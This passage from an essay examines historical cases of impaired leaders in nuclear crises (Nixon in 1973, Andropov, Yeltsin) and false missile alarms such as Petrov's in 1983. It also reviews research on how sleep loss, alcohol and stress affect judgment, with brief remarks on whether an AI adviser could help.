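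None of these papers covers the first hours after the attack, so they cannot rule out a drunken order that left no record. If Carver's story is true, it is the clearest known case of alcohol changing a nuclear decision and of staff reversing the change. For now it is a second-hand claim, too weak to support an argument about how leaders usually behave.

### The "loaded" president, October 1973

The evidence from October 1973 is far better, because transcripts of Kissinger's phone calls survive. CBS News reports more than 20,000 pages of them. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on October 6, and the United States and the Soviet Union were supplying opposite sides. Kissinger was by then secretary of state as well as national security adviser. Nixon was fighting to stay in office during the Watergate scandal, and on October 10 his vice president, Spiro Agnew, resigned over a separate corruption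 case.

On the evening of October 11, the British prime minister's office asked whether Nixon could take a call about the war. Kissinger asked his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, whether they could say no, saying, "When I talked to the president he was loaded." *When a 'Loaded' Nixon Confused Syria and Egypt During Yom Kippur War* (Green, 2019) links the remark to a 6:35 p.m. call in which Kissinger told Nixon that Israeli troops were 20 kilometers inside Syria, and Nixon replied with a barely intelligible comment about Egypt and looking across the desert. Green puts the remark half an hour after that call, while CBS News and Snopes put it just before 8 p.m.

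The transcript proves that Kissinger called Nixon drunk, and it is good evidence that Nixon was. But the only decision Kissinger made for him was whether to answer the phone, and Nixon could still discuss politics. In the same conversation about Syria, he discussed four candidates for vice president and agreed with Kissinger that Gerald Ford was "safe". He nominated Ford the next day.

In the three days after the October 11 call, Nixon judged the war better than his sober advisers did, according to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history by the Pentagon's own OSD Historical Office. Kissinger wanted to supply Israel quietly with chartered planes, but the airlines were unwilling to provide them. Nixon insisted on a large, open military airlift, arguing that the United States would get as much blame for three planes as for 300. The history credits him with "a far greater grasp of the problem".

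### The alert of October 24

Nixon was in a worse state two weeks later. On October 20 he had forced out the Watergate special prosecutor, and Democrats in Congress were increasingly calling for his impeachment. In the following days he reportedly drank heavily and played the piano alone in the White House. On the evening of October 24 he phoned Kissinger and said his enemies wanted to kill the president and might succeed. Kissinger recalled that Nixon was "as agitated and emotional as I had ever heard him".

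At 9:35 p.m. the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, called Kissinger and read him a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Israeli forces were encircling an Egyptian army despite a cease-fire, and Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops enforce it together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone.

Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. Half an hour later Kissinger told Haig that Nixon "would just start charging around" if they involved him before they had analyzed the letter. Haig replied that Nixon had to be part of everything they did, but when Kissinger again asked about waking him, he changed the subject. Haig wanted the meeting held at the White House instead of the State Department, where it would be easier to present as an exercise of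 the president's authority.

Kissinger, Haig, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, Admiral Thomas Moorer, CIA director William Colby and two aides began meeting at about 10:40 p.m. None of them held elected office. At 11:41 Moorer ordered American nuclear and conventional forces around the world to DEFCON 3, their highest readiness for war with the Soviet Union since the Cuban Missile Crisis. The group also sent aircraft carriers toward the fighting, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and drafted a stern reply to Brezhnev, which went out in Nixon's name at 5:40 a.m. Nixon approved these actions in the morning.

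The participants later gave conflicting accounts of Nixon's role. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), Nixon says he told Haig to hold the meeting and wanted "even the shock of a military alert". Haig wrote that Nixon waved him off, saying "You know what I want, Al", but gave no specific order for an alert. Schlesinger told reporters two days later that the president had been in complete command. In 2007 he recalled Haig going back and forth with Nixon's approvals. The Pentagon historians suspect that Haig was putting on a show for the others or that Schlesinger misremembered.

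Scholars also disagree about what was wrong with Nixon. Jussi Hanhimäki wrote that Nixon had been drinking and was in no condition to decide, while Dallek wondered whether sedatives were involved. The phone transcripts and Moorer's notes are strong evidence that aides chose the alert without consulting the president, and Kissinger's account is good evidence that Nixon was distraught. The evidence that he was drunk that night is much weaker. Popular retellings obscure this by merging the two evenings. Heeley, in *Nixon's Drunken Run-Ins With the Bomb*, moves the "loaded" call into the later crisis and has Nixon passed out drunk while his aides face the Soviets.

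Nixon's condition changed who made the decision but may not have changed the decision itself, since he endorsed the alert the next morning and boasted about it the day after. His condition also influenced his aides' reasoning. Kissinger believed that the Soviets had seen "a cripple facing impeachment" and were taking advantage, so he and Schlesinger wanted a response strong enough to prove that the government still worked.

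They had some real evidence of a threat. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the Soviet airlift to the Arab states had suddenly stopped, possibly to free the planes to carry troops. But the Pentagon historians conclude that Brezhnev was bluffing. He had added the threat to the letter himself, his government had no serious plan to intervene, and the Kremlin barely understood Watergate. An article summarized in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* likewise attributes Soviet behavior in the war to "bad crisis management" rather than an attempt to subvert American influence.

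The officials were sober, yet they came close to a false alarm error by raising the nuclear alert to stop an invasion that was probably not coming. They were not especially rested either, as the meeting lasted until about 3:30 a.m. and Kissinger then got three hours of sleep. Brezhnev deserves some of the credit for avoiding further escalation, because he rejected his colleagues' advice to mobilize Soviet forces. He supposed that troubles at home had strained Nixon's nerves, and said, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." Nixon had probably been asleep during the meeting.

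### Schlesinger's instructions, summer 1974

By the summer of 1974 Nixon was close to resigning, and Schlesinger worried about what Nixon might order. About two weeks after Nixon left office on August 9, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him at once of any order from the White House and not to act on it without his approval. Schlesinger had told journalists this himself over lunch, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*. Years later he confirmed that he had given such an instruction for orders that bypassed him, and said he wanted to protect the chain of command.

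That version covers White House orders in general. Axios' *First look* (2022) quotes a more dramatic version from a book by the journalist Garrett Graff, in which Schlesinger sent word that commanders should check any nuclear launch order with him or Kissinger before carrying it out. Graff's witness is an officer who asked to remain anonymous.

*The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, a History News Network article by a historian who had interviewed senior officers in the 1980s, rejects the story altogether. He found no document or official to support it. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did send commanders a message on August 8 advising increased vigilance, but Schlesinger's own message the next day was a routine pledge of loyalty to President Ford. One retired general was insulted by the idea that the military needed the reminder.

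Taylor writes in a history magazine that Schlesinger spoke to Brown in July and that Brown later confirmed this. But in the remarks Taylor quotes, Brown explains how normal procedures would stop a president from sending troops an order without the Pentagon knowing. This partly supports Schlesinger's general account but not the nuclear version. The Pentagon's historians also accept the general account. The OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence* describes a scheme to vet and possibly cancel orders from Nixon or his staff.

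Schlesinger probably gave an informal instruction about White House orders, which may or may not have mentioned nuclear weapons, but nobody ever had to apply it. By August Nixon had accepted that he would resign, and the History News Network article describes him as "a broken, defeated man" who was unlikely to attempt anything the instruction guarded against. The episode is good evidence of what Schlesinger feared, but Nixon made no decision in it that impairment could have changed.

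### Andropov, 1983

Yuri Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982, and his kidneys failed about three months later. He depended on dialysis, made his last public appearance in August 1983, spent the autumn in hospital and died in February 1984. The Kremlin's chief physician, Yevgeny Chazov, described the illness in his memoirs, and Andropov's long absence from public view supports his account.

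These were also some of the tensest months of the Cold War. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, but air defense commanders made that decision, not Andropov. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) treats the exercise as a case worth studying but acknowledges the dispute.

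Andropov's illness is a poor explanation for the war scare, because his suspicions of the West predated his kidney failure. In 1981, as head of the KGB, he helped start a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. No available record shows him making a nuclear decision from his hospital bed. But his illness meant that for months nobody outside a small circle could have been sure who would have answered a real warning.

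### Yeltsin and the Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his military commanders. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

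Yeltsin drank heavily, and this was widely known. The previous September he had failed to get off his plane at Shannon airport, where the Irish prime minister was waiting for him, and a deputy prime minister went out in his place. Yeltsin said that he had overslept. The standard accounts of the January incident contain no evidence that he had been drinking that day, and his habits alone don't show that he was drunk that morning. They did make it more likely that he would be drunk on any given day, which is a fair reason to worry about leaving a nuclear decision to him.

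The level of danger is also uncertain. The claim that Yeltsin came close to a decision depends heavily on his own public remarks, and some specialists think he and later writers exaggerated. Whatever his condition, the false alarm began with a lost notice and ended after the radars had tracked the rocket for longer.

### How often the leader was really alone

| Case | Evidence of impairment at the time | Effect on the decision |
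|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, October 1962 | Strong, from medical files | None apparent on the tapes |
| Savitsky on B-59, October 1962 | Strong for heat and bad air | Perhaps an outburst, but he surfaced without firing |
| Nixon, April 1969 | Weak, one second-hand claim | Unknown |
| Nixon, October 11, 1973 | Good, from a phone transcript | He missed a call from the British prime minister |
| Nixon, October 24, 1973 | Good for distress, weak for alcohol | Aides decided without him |
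| Nixon, summer 1974 | Mixed | He gave no order that mattered |
| Andropov, 1983 | Strong, from memoirs and his absence | No known nuclear decision |
| Yeltsin, January 1995 | None for that day | None apparent |

None of these cases provides good evidence that an impaired leader made a worse nuclear decision than a healthy one would have made. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because there are only eight cases and many of the records are still secret. In some of the most worrying cases, other people kept the leader away from the decision, so those cases reveal little about how well leaders decide when impaired.

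The historical baseline for judging an AI adviser is often an impaired leader with staff, rather than the lone impaired leader usually imagined in the fairness argument. When Nixon seemed unfit, his staff noticed and acted, and even in a submarine cut off from Moscow, the captain had two officers to talk to. A leader with staff is a harder baseline for an AI adviser to beat, because the staff already catch some of the errors that the adviser is supposed to catch.

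It is also an imperfect baseline. On October 24 an AI adviser would have been advising Kissinger, whose main problem was misreading Brezhnev. It could have pointed out that Brezhnev's letter might be a bluff. But it would have had the same reports of alerted airborne divisions, and nobody in Washington had the Soviet evidence that later settled the question.

### The danger of working around a leader

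A government can't simply rely on aides to repeat what Kissinger and Haig did. The law gave the decision to the president, and voters had chosen him to make it. When Ford learned what Schlesinger had told the press, he called it "inexcusable", partly because it suggested that military commanders might take part in something illegal.

The aides who declare a leader unfit may also have aims of their own. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Kissinger, while negotiating in Moscow a few days before the alert, refused to follow an instruction from Nixon over a disagreement about policy, not in response to drunkenness. Locker (2026), in *Secret Coup in the White House*, argues from recently declassified documents that Haig and other staff worked to remove Nixon from office. If Locker is right, Haig, who decided not to wake Nixon and told the others what the president wanted,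 was not a neutral judge of Nixon's condition.

Kissinger's opinions of other people's sanity also deserve some skepticism. In the two days after the alert, he called Nixon a "crazy bastard", Brezhnev "a maniac", Schlesinger "insane" and the people running the Pentagon "crazy", according to OSD Historical Office transcripts. Some of this was just how he talked, so Nixon's own garbled remark about Egypt deserves more weight than Kissinger's description of him.

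Secret workarounds can also confuse an adversary. Brezhnev received a letter in Nixon's name that Nixon had not seen, and the next day Nixon publicly claimed credit for facing him down. Kissinger thought this so provocative that he had Haig phone Dobrynin, in the president's name, to say that the president had not really meant it. After that, the Soviets increasingly regarded Kissinger and Schlesinger as the more credible voices of American policy. In a faster crisis, uncertainty about who speaks for a government could cause a false alarm error.

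Officers who delay a drunken order might also delay a justified one, which would be a missed warning error. An enemy who learned that American commanders planned to check launch orders with someone else might doubt that the United States would retaliate. This gives officials a reason to keep such arrangements quiet, but then nobody can examine whether they are lawful or would work. Such arrangements have not disappeared. *Peril*, by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, says that in the last days of Donald Trump's first term General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought he needed to do what the book calls "pulling a Schlesinger", as quoted in Coffee or Die.

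Working around an impaired leader also takes time. Haig could leave Nixon asleep because Brezhnev's letter did not require an answer within minutes, and in Carver's story the chiefs had until morning. If missiles were on their way and the president had ten minutes to decide, his aides would have to wake him or miss the chance to respond. Workarounds also depend on controlling whom the president talks to. A president who could consult an AI adviser alone would have less need of the people who might notice that he was slurring his words.

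Formal transfers of power avoid many of these problems. Before his heart surgery in November 1996, Yeltsin signed over his powers, including control of nuclear weapons, to his prime minister, then took them back about a day later. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution lets a president do something similar. It also allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to declare the president unable to serve, but this was impossible on October 24, 1973, because Agnew had resigned as vice president and Congress had not yet confirmed Ford. The amendment is also better suited to planned surgery than to sudden, brief impairment. Snopes notes that it does not address what should happen when a president is temporarily drunk.

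## What sleep loss, alcohol and stress do to judgment

Psychologists study impaired judgment by testing volunteers rested and then tired, or sober and then drunk. They have found that impairment damages some parts of judgment far more than others, and that it does not reliably make people more aggressive. Historians cannot make the same comparison for the October 1973 alert, because they cannot rerun it with a calm and sober Nixon.

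### Tiredness compared with alcohol

In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) tested 40 people on a hand-eye coordination task, once during a long period without sleep and once while drinking. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for drivers in many countries.

Other Australian researchers later tried a wider range of tests on 39 people, 30 from a road transport company and nine from the army. Each person drank to a blood alcohol level of about 0.1 percent on one occasion and stayed awake for 28 hours on another. On most tests, people again did about as badly after 17 to 19 hours awake as they did at 0.05 percent. A president who gets up at six has been awake for 17 hours by eleven at night, even on a day without a crisis.

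The size of the effect varied greatly between tests:

| Measure | At 0.05 percent alcohol | At 0.1 percent alcohol | After about 23 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms while watching a clock for rare signals | Up by more than half | Tripled | Tripled |
| Missed signals in a reaction-time test | Tripled | Almost seven times as many | Almost tripled |
| Speed of response in the clock test | 8 to 15 percent slower | 42 percent slower | 57 percent slower |
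| Logical reasoning about sentences | Very little change | About 10 percent worse | 5 to 10 percent worse |

A duty officer who watches for launches does work much like the clock test, while a president's work is closer to the reasoning test, on which neither alcohol nor sleep loss hurt performance much.

The equivalence with alcohol is also less exact than it sounds. The researchers calculated the 17 to 19 hours only from people whose performance fell below the level seen with alcohol, and on some measures of accuracy about 40 percent of participants did. *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness* (Falleti, Maruff and colleagues, 2003) criticized earlier studies for failing to account for people improving at a test when they repeat it, and for using a poor statistic to measure changes in performance.

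People may not notice how impaired they are. In the driving simulator experiment *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, sleep loss slowed people's braking and lane changes by 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for alcohol. Yet they felt equally impaired by both. After coffee, the tired drivers felt better but drove worse. A leader's feeling that he is fit to decide is therefore weak evidence that he is.

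### Failing to update

A sleepless night does little harm to people's reasoning from a fixed set of facts, but it impairs their ability to change a plan when the facts change. In *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making*, Harrison and Horne (1999) had ten trained and highly motivated people play a realistic marketing game, once after sleeping and once during 36 hours awake. Sleep loss did not affect their performance on a critical reasoning test, but after 32 to 36 hours awake their play in the game collapsed. They repeated moves that no longer worked and had trouble grasping that the situation had changed.

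Researchers at Washington State University isolated the same weakness in an experiment with 26 adults, half of whom stayed awake for 62 hours. The volunteers learned from feedback when to respond, and then the researchers reversed the rule. According to WSU's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters*, sleep loss may hinder the ability to adapt to the unexpected. Both samples were small, at ten and 26 people, but the two studies found the same difficulty on very different tasks.

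Tired people may be especially bad at learning from bad news. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, had 37 male students play a dice game during 36 hours awake. The students shifted toward riskier bets, and they still used feedback well after wins but not after losses. Brain scans in *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007) are consistent with this. After 24 hours awake, people reacted more strongly to the prospect of a large gain and less strongly to losses.

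Sleep loss also weakens inhibition, the ability to hold back a response one is about to make. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, kept 40 people awake for 40 hours and tested them on releasing a mouse button for some pictures but not others. They became slower and made more errors. Three hours in bed restored their speed but not their inhibition, and they needed an eight-hour night to recover completely. Kissinger slept about three hours after the 1973 alert meeting, which on this evidence might have left him quick but still prone to mistakes.

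### Risk and moral judgment

In *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation*, William Killgore, a US Army research psychologist, and his colleagues studied how sleep loss affects risk-taking. They used a card game that tests whether people can weigh large wins against later losses. The 34 participants drew cards from decks, some of which offered large wins but lost money over time. When rested, they soon learned to avoid those decks, but after 49.5 hours awake they favored them.

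In *Caffeine protects against increased risk-taking propensity during severe sleep deprivation*, 25 adults stayed awake for 75 hours and earned rewards by inflating a virtual balloon that might burst. By the end, the placebo group was taking more risks but the caffeine group was not. According to Medical Xpress' *Caffeine intake prevents risk taking after extreme sleep deprivation* (2009), Killgore suggested that there may be a "breaking point" after which self-control fails suddenly. That would help explain why researchers found no change in risk-taking when they used the same task after only 24 hours awake, in an experiment described in The Medical Republic's *Sleep deprivation isn’t great for risky jobs*.

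Reviews of the wider literature show the same mixture. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) covered 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen found worse decisions after sleep loss, nine found more risk-taking, and six found no significant effect. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because the tasks differed too much. An earlier review, cited in *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage*, linked sleep loss to riskier decisions in 25 of 32 studies. These counts show how often researchers found an effect, but not how large it was.

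Several short nights can be worse for judgment than one sleepless night. In two experiments that Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues reviewed, 42 young adults took more risks after five nights of five hours' sleep, while 32 others did not after one night without sleep. Leaders in a week-long nuclear crisis are more likely to sleep badly every night than to stay awake for 75 hours.

Sleep loss slows moral judgment. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), Killgore's team gave 26 healthy adults moral dilemmas. After 53 hours awake, the participants took longer to answer the emotionally charged dilemmas, but not the others. Those with high emotional intelligence changed their judgments less. According to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, Killgore interpreted the result as slower deliberation, not a decline in morality.

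The most realistic of these experiments took place at the Norwegian naval academy. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers’ ability*, tested 62 cadets in ship simulators, once rested and once after five days with about two and a half hours of sleep a day. Before each mission, the cadets wrote down every tactical and moral problem they could foresee. Tired cadets listed 3.5 tactical problems on average instead of 4.7, and two moral problems instead of three. The problems they did list were not significantly less important on average. Missing some problems still matters, because a leader who overlooks the possibility of a false alarm will not ask anyone to check for one.

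### Alcohol

Alcohol slows responses and increases both misses and false alarms, as the table shows, though simple reasoning mostly holds up at moderate doses. Short sleep strengthens alcohol's sedative effect. *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function* reports that 0.4 grams per kilogram of body weight sedated people who had spent five hours a night in bed for five days as much as twice that dose sedated people who had spent eight. The effects can also outlast the alcohol. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* describes young pilots who drank in the evening and still flew a simulator worse more than 14 hours later, when there was no alcohol left in their blood.

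The effect of alcohol on caution depends on what the drinker is paying attention to. Psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed in *Alcohol Myopia* (1990) that drunk people respond to whatever is most obvious and neglect whatever takes effort to consider. Tara MacDonald and colleagues later tested this by stamping bar patrons' hands. Drunk patrons whose stamp warned that AIDS kills were less willing than sober ones to have unprotected sex. If the same is true of leaders, a drunk president might be reckless when an aide describes an insult but timid when an aide describes the casualties.

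### Acute stress, fear and anger

Stress affects judgment differently from sleep loss. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Grant Shields and colleagues pooled experiments on acute stress and found that it impaired working memory and flexible thinking but slightly improved people's ability to stop an action, which sleep loss impairs. Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, found that stressed people took more risks overall, but the effect appeared only in tasks where risk-taking was a bad strategy. Stress may therefore impair people's ability to work out the better strategy more than it increases their appetite for risk. Sleep loss can also add to stress. The review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* describes an experiment in which people who had missed a night's sleep found a mildly stressful task more stressful than rested people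 did.

The particular emotion also matters. Daniel Post, Paul Slovic and Rose McDermott explain in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs) that fear makes people see more risk and choose more cautiously, while anger does the reverse. They asked people how they would feel if an adversary escalated sharply against the United States. In their military sample, 89 percent expected high levels of anger and only 29 percent high levels of fear. This is a reason to worry about escalation, although people do not always predict their emotions well, and it is easier to feel angry than afraid about an imaginary attack.

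A frightened leader may be safer than an angry one, though arguments for AI advice often group him with the drunk leader. But he may also miss a real attack because he cannot bear to believe it is happening.

### Psychic numbing

Judgment can fail even without impairment. Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, has spent years studying psychic numbing, the weakening of concern as the number of victims grows. A single death can be unbearable, yet people hardly feel the difference between one million deaths and two million. Post, Slovic and McDermott imagine a president who must kill a random civilian in the room before receiving the launch codes, a killing that would feel more real to him than the millions that would follow.

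One survey experiment described a war with Iran that the United States expected to win without nuclear weapons. Respondents could continue the ground war or end it quickly with a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians. When the researchers added the option of a strike that would kill 100,000, 37.4 percent of respondents changed their preference, and more became willing to use nuclear weapons because the smaller strike looked merciful beside the larger one. A president choosing from a prepared list of strikes may make the same comparison.

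Numbing can also lower the threshold at which a leader responds to a warning. If a mistaken nuclear war would be nine times as bad as a late response, he should respond only when he is at least 90 percent sure the attack is real. But if his concern grows only with the square root of the harm, the war will feel three times as bad, and his threshold will fall to 75 percent. The square root is an illustration, since nobody has measured how presidents feel about such numbers. Any numbing that reduces his concern about the larger harm proportionally more than about the smaller one will make him more likely to respond to a false alarm.

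McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, describes the prominence effect, another bias that works in the same direction. When people have to justify a choice, they tend to put their own side's safety above almost everything else. A leader who does this gives more weight to the harm of missing a real attack and less to the harm of starting a war by mistake.

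McDermott is most concerned with overconfidence. In one set of war games, players who overrated their chances were more likely to attack. McDermott also discusses the illusion of validity, which means trusting a prediction too much because it makes a good story. In a study by Scott Plous, people thought a nuclear war following a NATO-Soviet conflict was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind, which can't be true because the second category includes the first.

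These biases are stronger under time pressure, when people rely on quick, emotional judgment. McDermott expects them to have the most influence in regimes where one leader faces few constraints and prefers loyal advisers to competent ones. But rested, sober people have them too, so neither sleep nor a sober deputy would remove them. McDermott doubts that AI would help, because it "simply replicates human errors at scale". The evidence cited for this concerns sexist stereotypes, not nuclear judgment. The claim also fits biases better than impairments, since a language model may have learned overconfidence from human writing but does not get tired.

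### From volunteers to leaders

No experiment has tested how a head of government responds to a false missile warning after 53 hours awake. The volunteers in existing studies were mostly students, cadets and other healthy adults, who usually worked alone on tasks lasting minutes. In the studies that Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues reviewed, the average age ranged from about 20 to 48. Leaders are usually older, have survived a long selection process, and have people around them.

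Experience protects some skills. Olsen and colleagues suspect that the quality of their cadets' answers did not drop because training had made the obvious problems almost automatic. But nuclear decisions are rarely routine, and leaders lack the repeated practice and quick feedback that Kahneman thought good intuition needs. Exercises could provide some of both, but former officials told Messmer and colleagues that senior people sometimes think they do not need more training.

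Choosing leaders for their good judgment may not help much either. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* describes an earlier experiment by Olsen in which the cadets whose moral reasoning was best when rested saw it decline the most when tired. Political careers may also select for the wrong trait, since people who rose to power by trusting their instincts have good reason to keep trusting them.

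The biggest difference between a leader and a laboratory volunteer is that the leader has advisers. A rested colleague can point out that the situation has changed, which Harrison and Horne's players failed to notice. But advisers often lose sleep in the same crisis, and the leader can avoid the ones who disagree. In 1980, President Carter held decisive meetings on the Iran hostage rescue when he knew that Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state who opposed it, would be away.

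The experiments are good evidence that a badly tired or drunk leader would judge worse than the same leader rested and sober, because the effects appear in motivated and trained people as well as in bored students. They give little indication of how much worse, so no percentage from a balloon game or a clock test can serve as a president's error rate.

### Which error becomes more likely

In the clock test, tiredness increased missed signals by more than 40 percent and tripled false alarms between early evening and five in the morning. Someone who had only become jumpier would have raised more false alarms but missed fewer signals.

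Findings about risk-taking are harder to apply to a nuclear crisis. In the balloon game, the risky choice is to keep pumping. In a crisis, a strike risks starting a war by mistake, but waiting risks losing the missiles in their silos, so a leader who has become more willing to take risks could choose either.

Rigid thinking can also cause either error, depending on what the leader believed first. Suppose that a radar would detect 95 percent of real attacks and would wrongly detect an attack in 5 percent of harmless events. A detection should then multiply the odds of an attack by 19, and a clear screen should divide them by 19. Imagine that a tired leader gives this evidence only half its proper weight, so that he multiplies or divides by the square root of 19, about 4.4:

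| Belief before the radar report | Radar report | Rested leader's new estimate | Tired leader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent chance of attack | Nothing detected | 32 percent | 67 percent |
| 10 percent chance of attack | Attack detected | 68 percent | 33 percent |

If both leaders respond whenever they judge the chance to be above 50 percent, only the tired one responds in the first case and only the rested one in the second. The numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that tiredness makes leaders more rigid is not evidence that it makes them more likely to escalate.

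Anger, numbing and the prominence effect give better reasons to expect false alarm errors, but a well-rested leader can be subject to all three. Slow deliberation is more likely to cause the opposite error, failing to respond to a real attack. A tired president who spends his ten minutes struggling with the moral choice and gives no order has in effect chosen to wait, which is right if the warning is false.

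## False alarms, rescues and the missing human error rate

Every recorded warning of a nuclear attack has turned out to be false, so the people who waited have always been right. That record alone doesn't show whether an AI adviser would do better. Researchers also need a human error rate, which requires counting both the errors people made and the warnings they judged. Four incidents between 1979 and 1983 show how hard it is to count either.

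### A simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. Engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

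The duty officers could check the display against the sensors. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute, and a conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off anyway, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

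### The 46-cent chip

Brown also told Carter that new rules had made a repeat of the November incident impossible. Seven months later NORAD's computers reported another false attack, for a different reason. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s.

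At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterward 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), the officers concluded that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Engineers then added a software check to catch the fault. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the check failed on June 6 and the bomber crews started their engines again.

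An adviser may have come closest to a serious mistake. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, wrote that William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a launch of 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

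The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980, which fits the hour better. If the June date is right, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president over an alert that, by Brown's account, the duty officers had suspected was false from the start. Gates may also have mixed up several nights in his account. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another false alarm, on October 3, 1979, when Odom heard that a submarine had fired a missile off Oregon.

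Official investigators disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. But auditors from GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that officers might have been more nervous if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

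People could also make the opposite error and miss a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning. The senators asked whether officers still hunting for a computer fault would have recognized a real attack that followed it.

### Petrov, September 1983

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: he thought the United States would attack with a barrage, he distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. According to Russia Matters, a satellite had misidentified sunlight reflecting off cloud tops as launches, and programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

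Petrov's reasoning was good but not conclusive. Five missiles might have been an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger attack. Real missiles would also have taken minutes to come within radar range, so the lack of radar confirmation proved little at first. In 2013 Petrov told the BBC that he thought the odds had been 50-50.

It is much less clear that Petrov prevented a war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three command centers above his would have assessed it. Some specialists also think the Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. If so, a false warning could have led Moscow to ready its forces, but not to launch missiles before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. But a CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025) concluded that the Soviet Union had a doctrine of launching on warning.

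### Perroots and Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later, NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 caused the trouble. Its aircraft carried dummy warheads and its headquarters used new message formats. American intelligence detected an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

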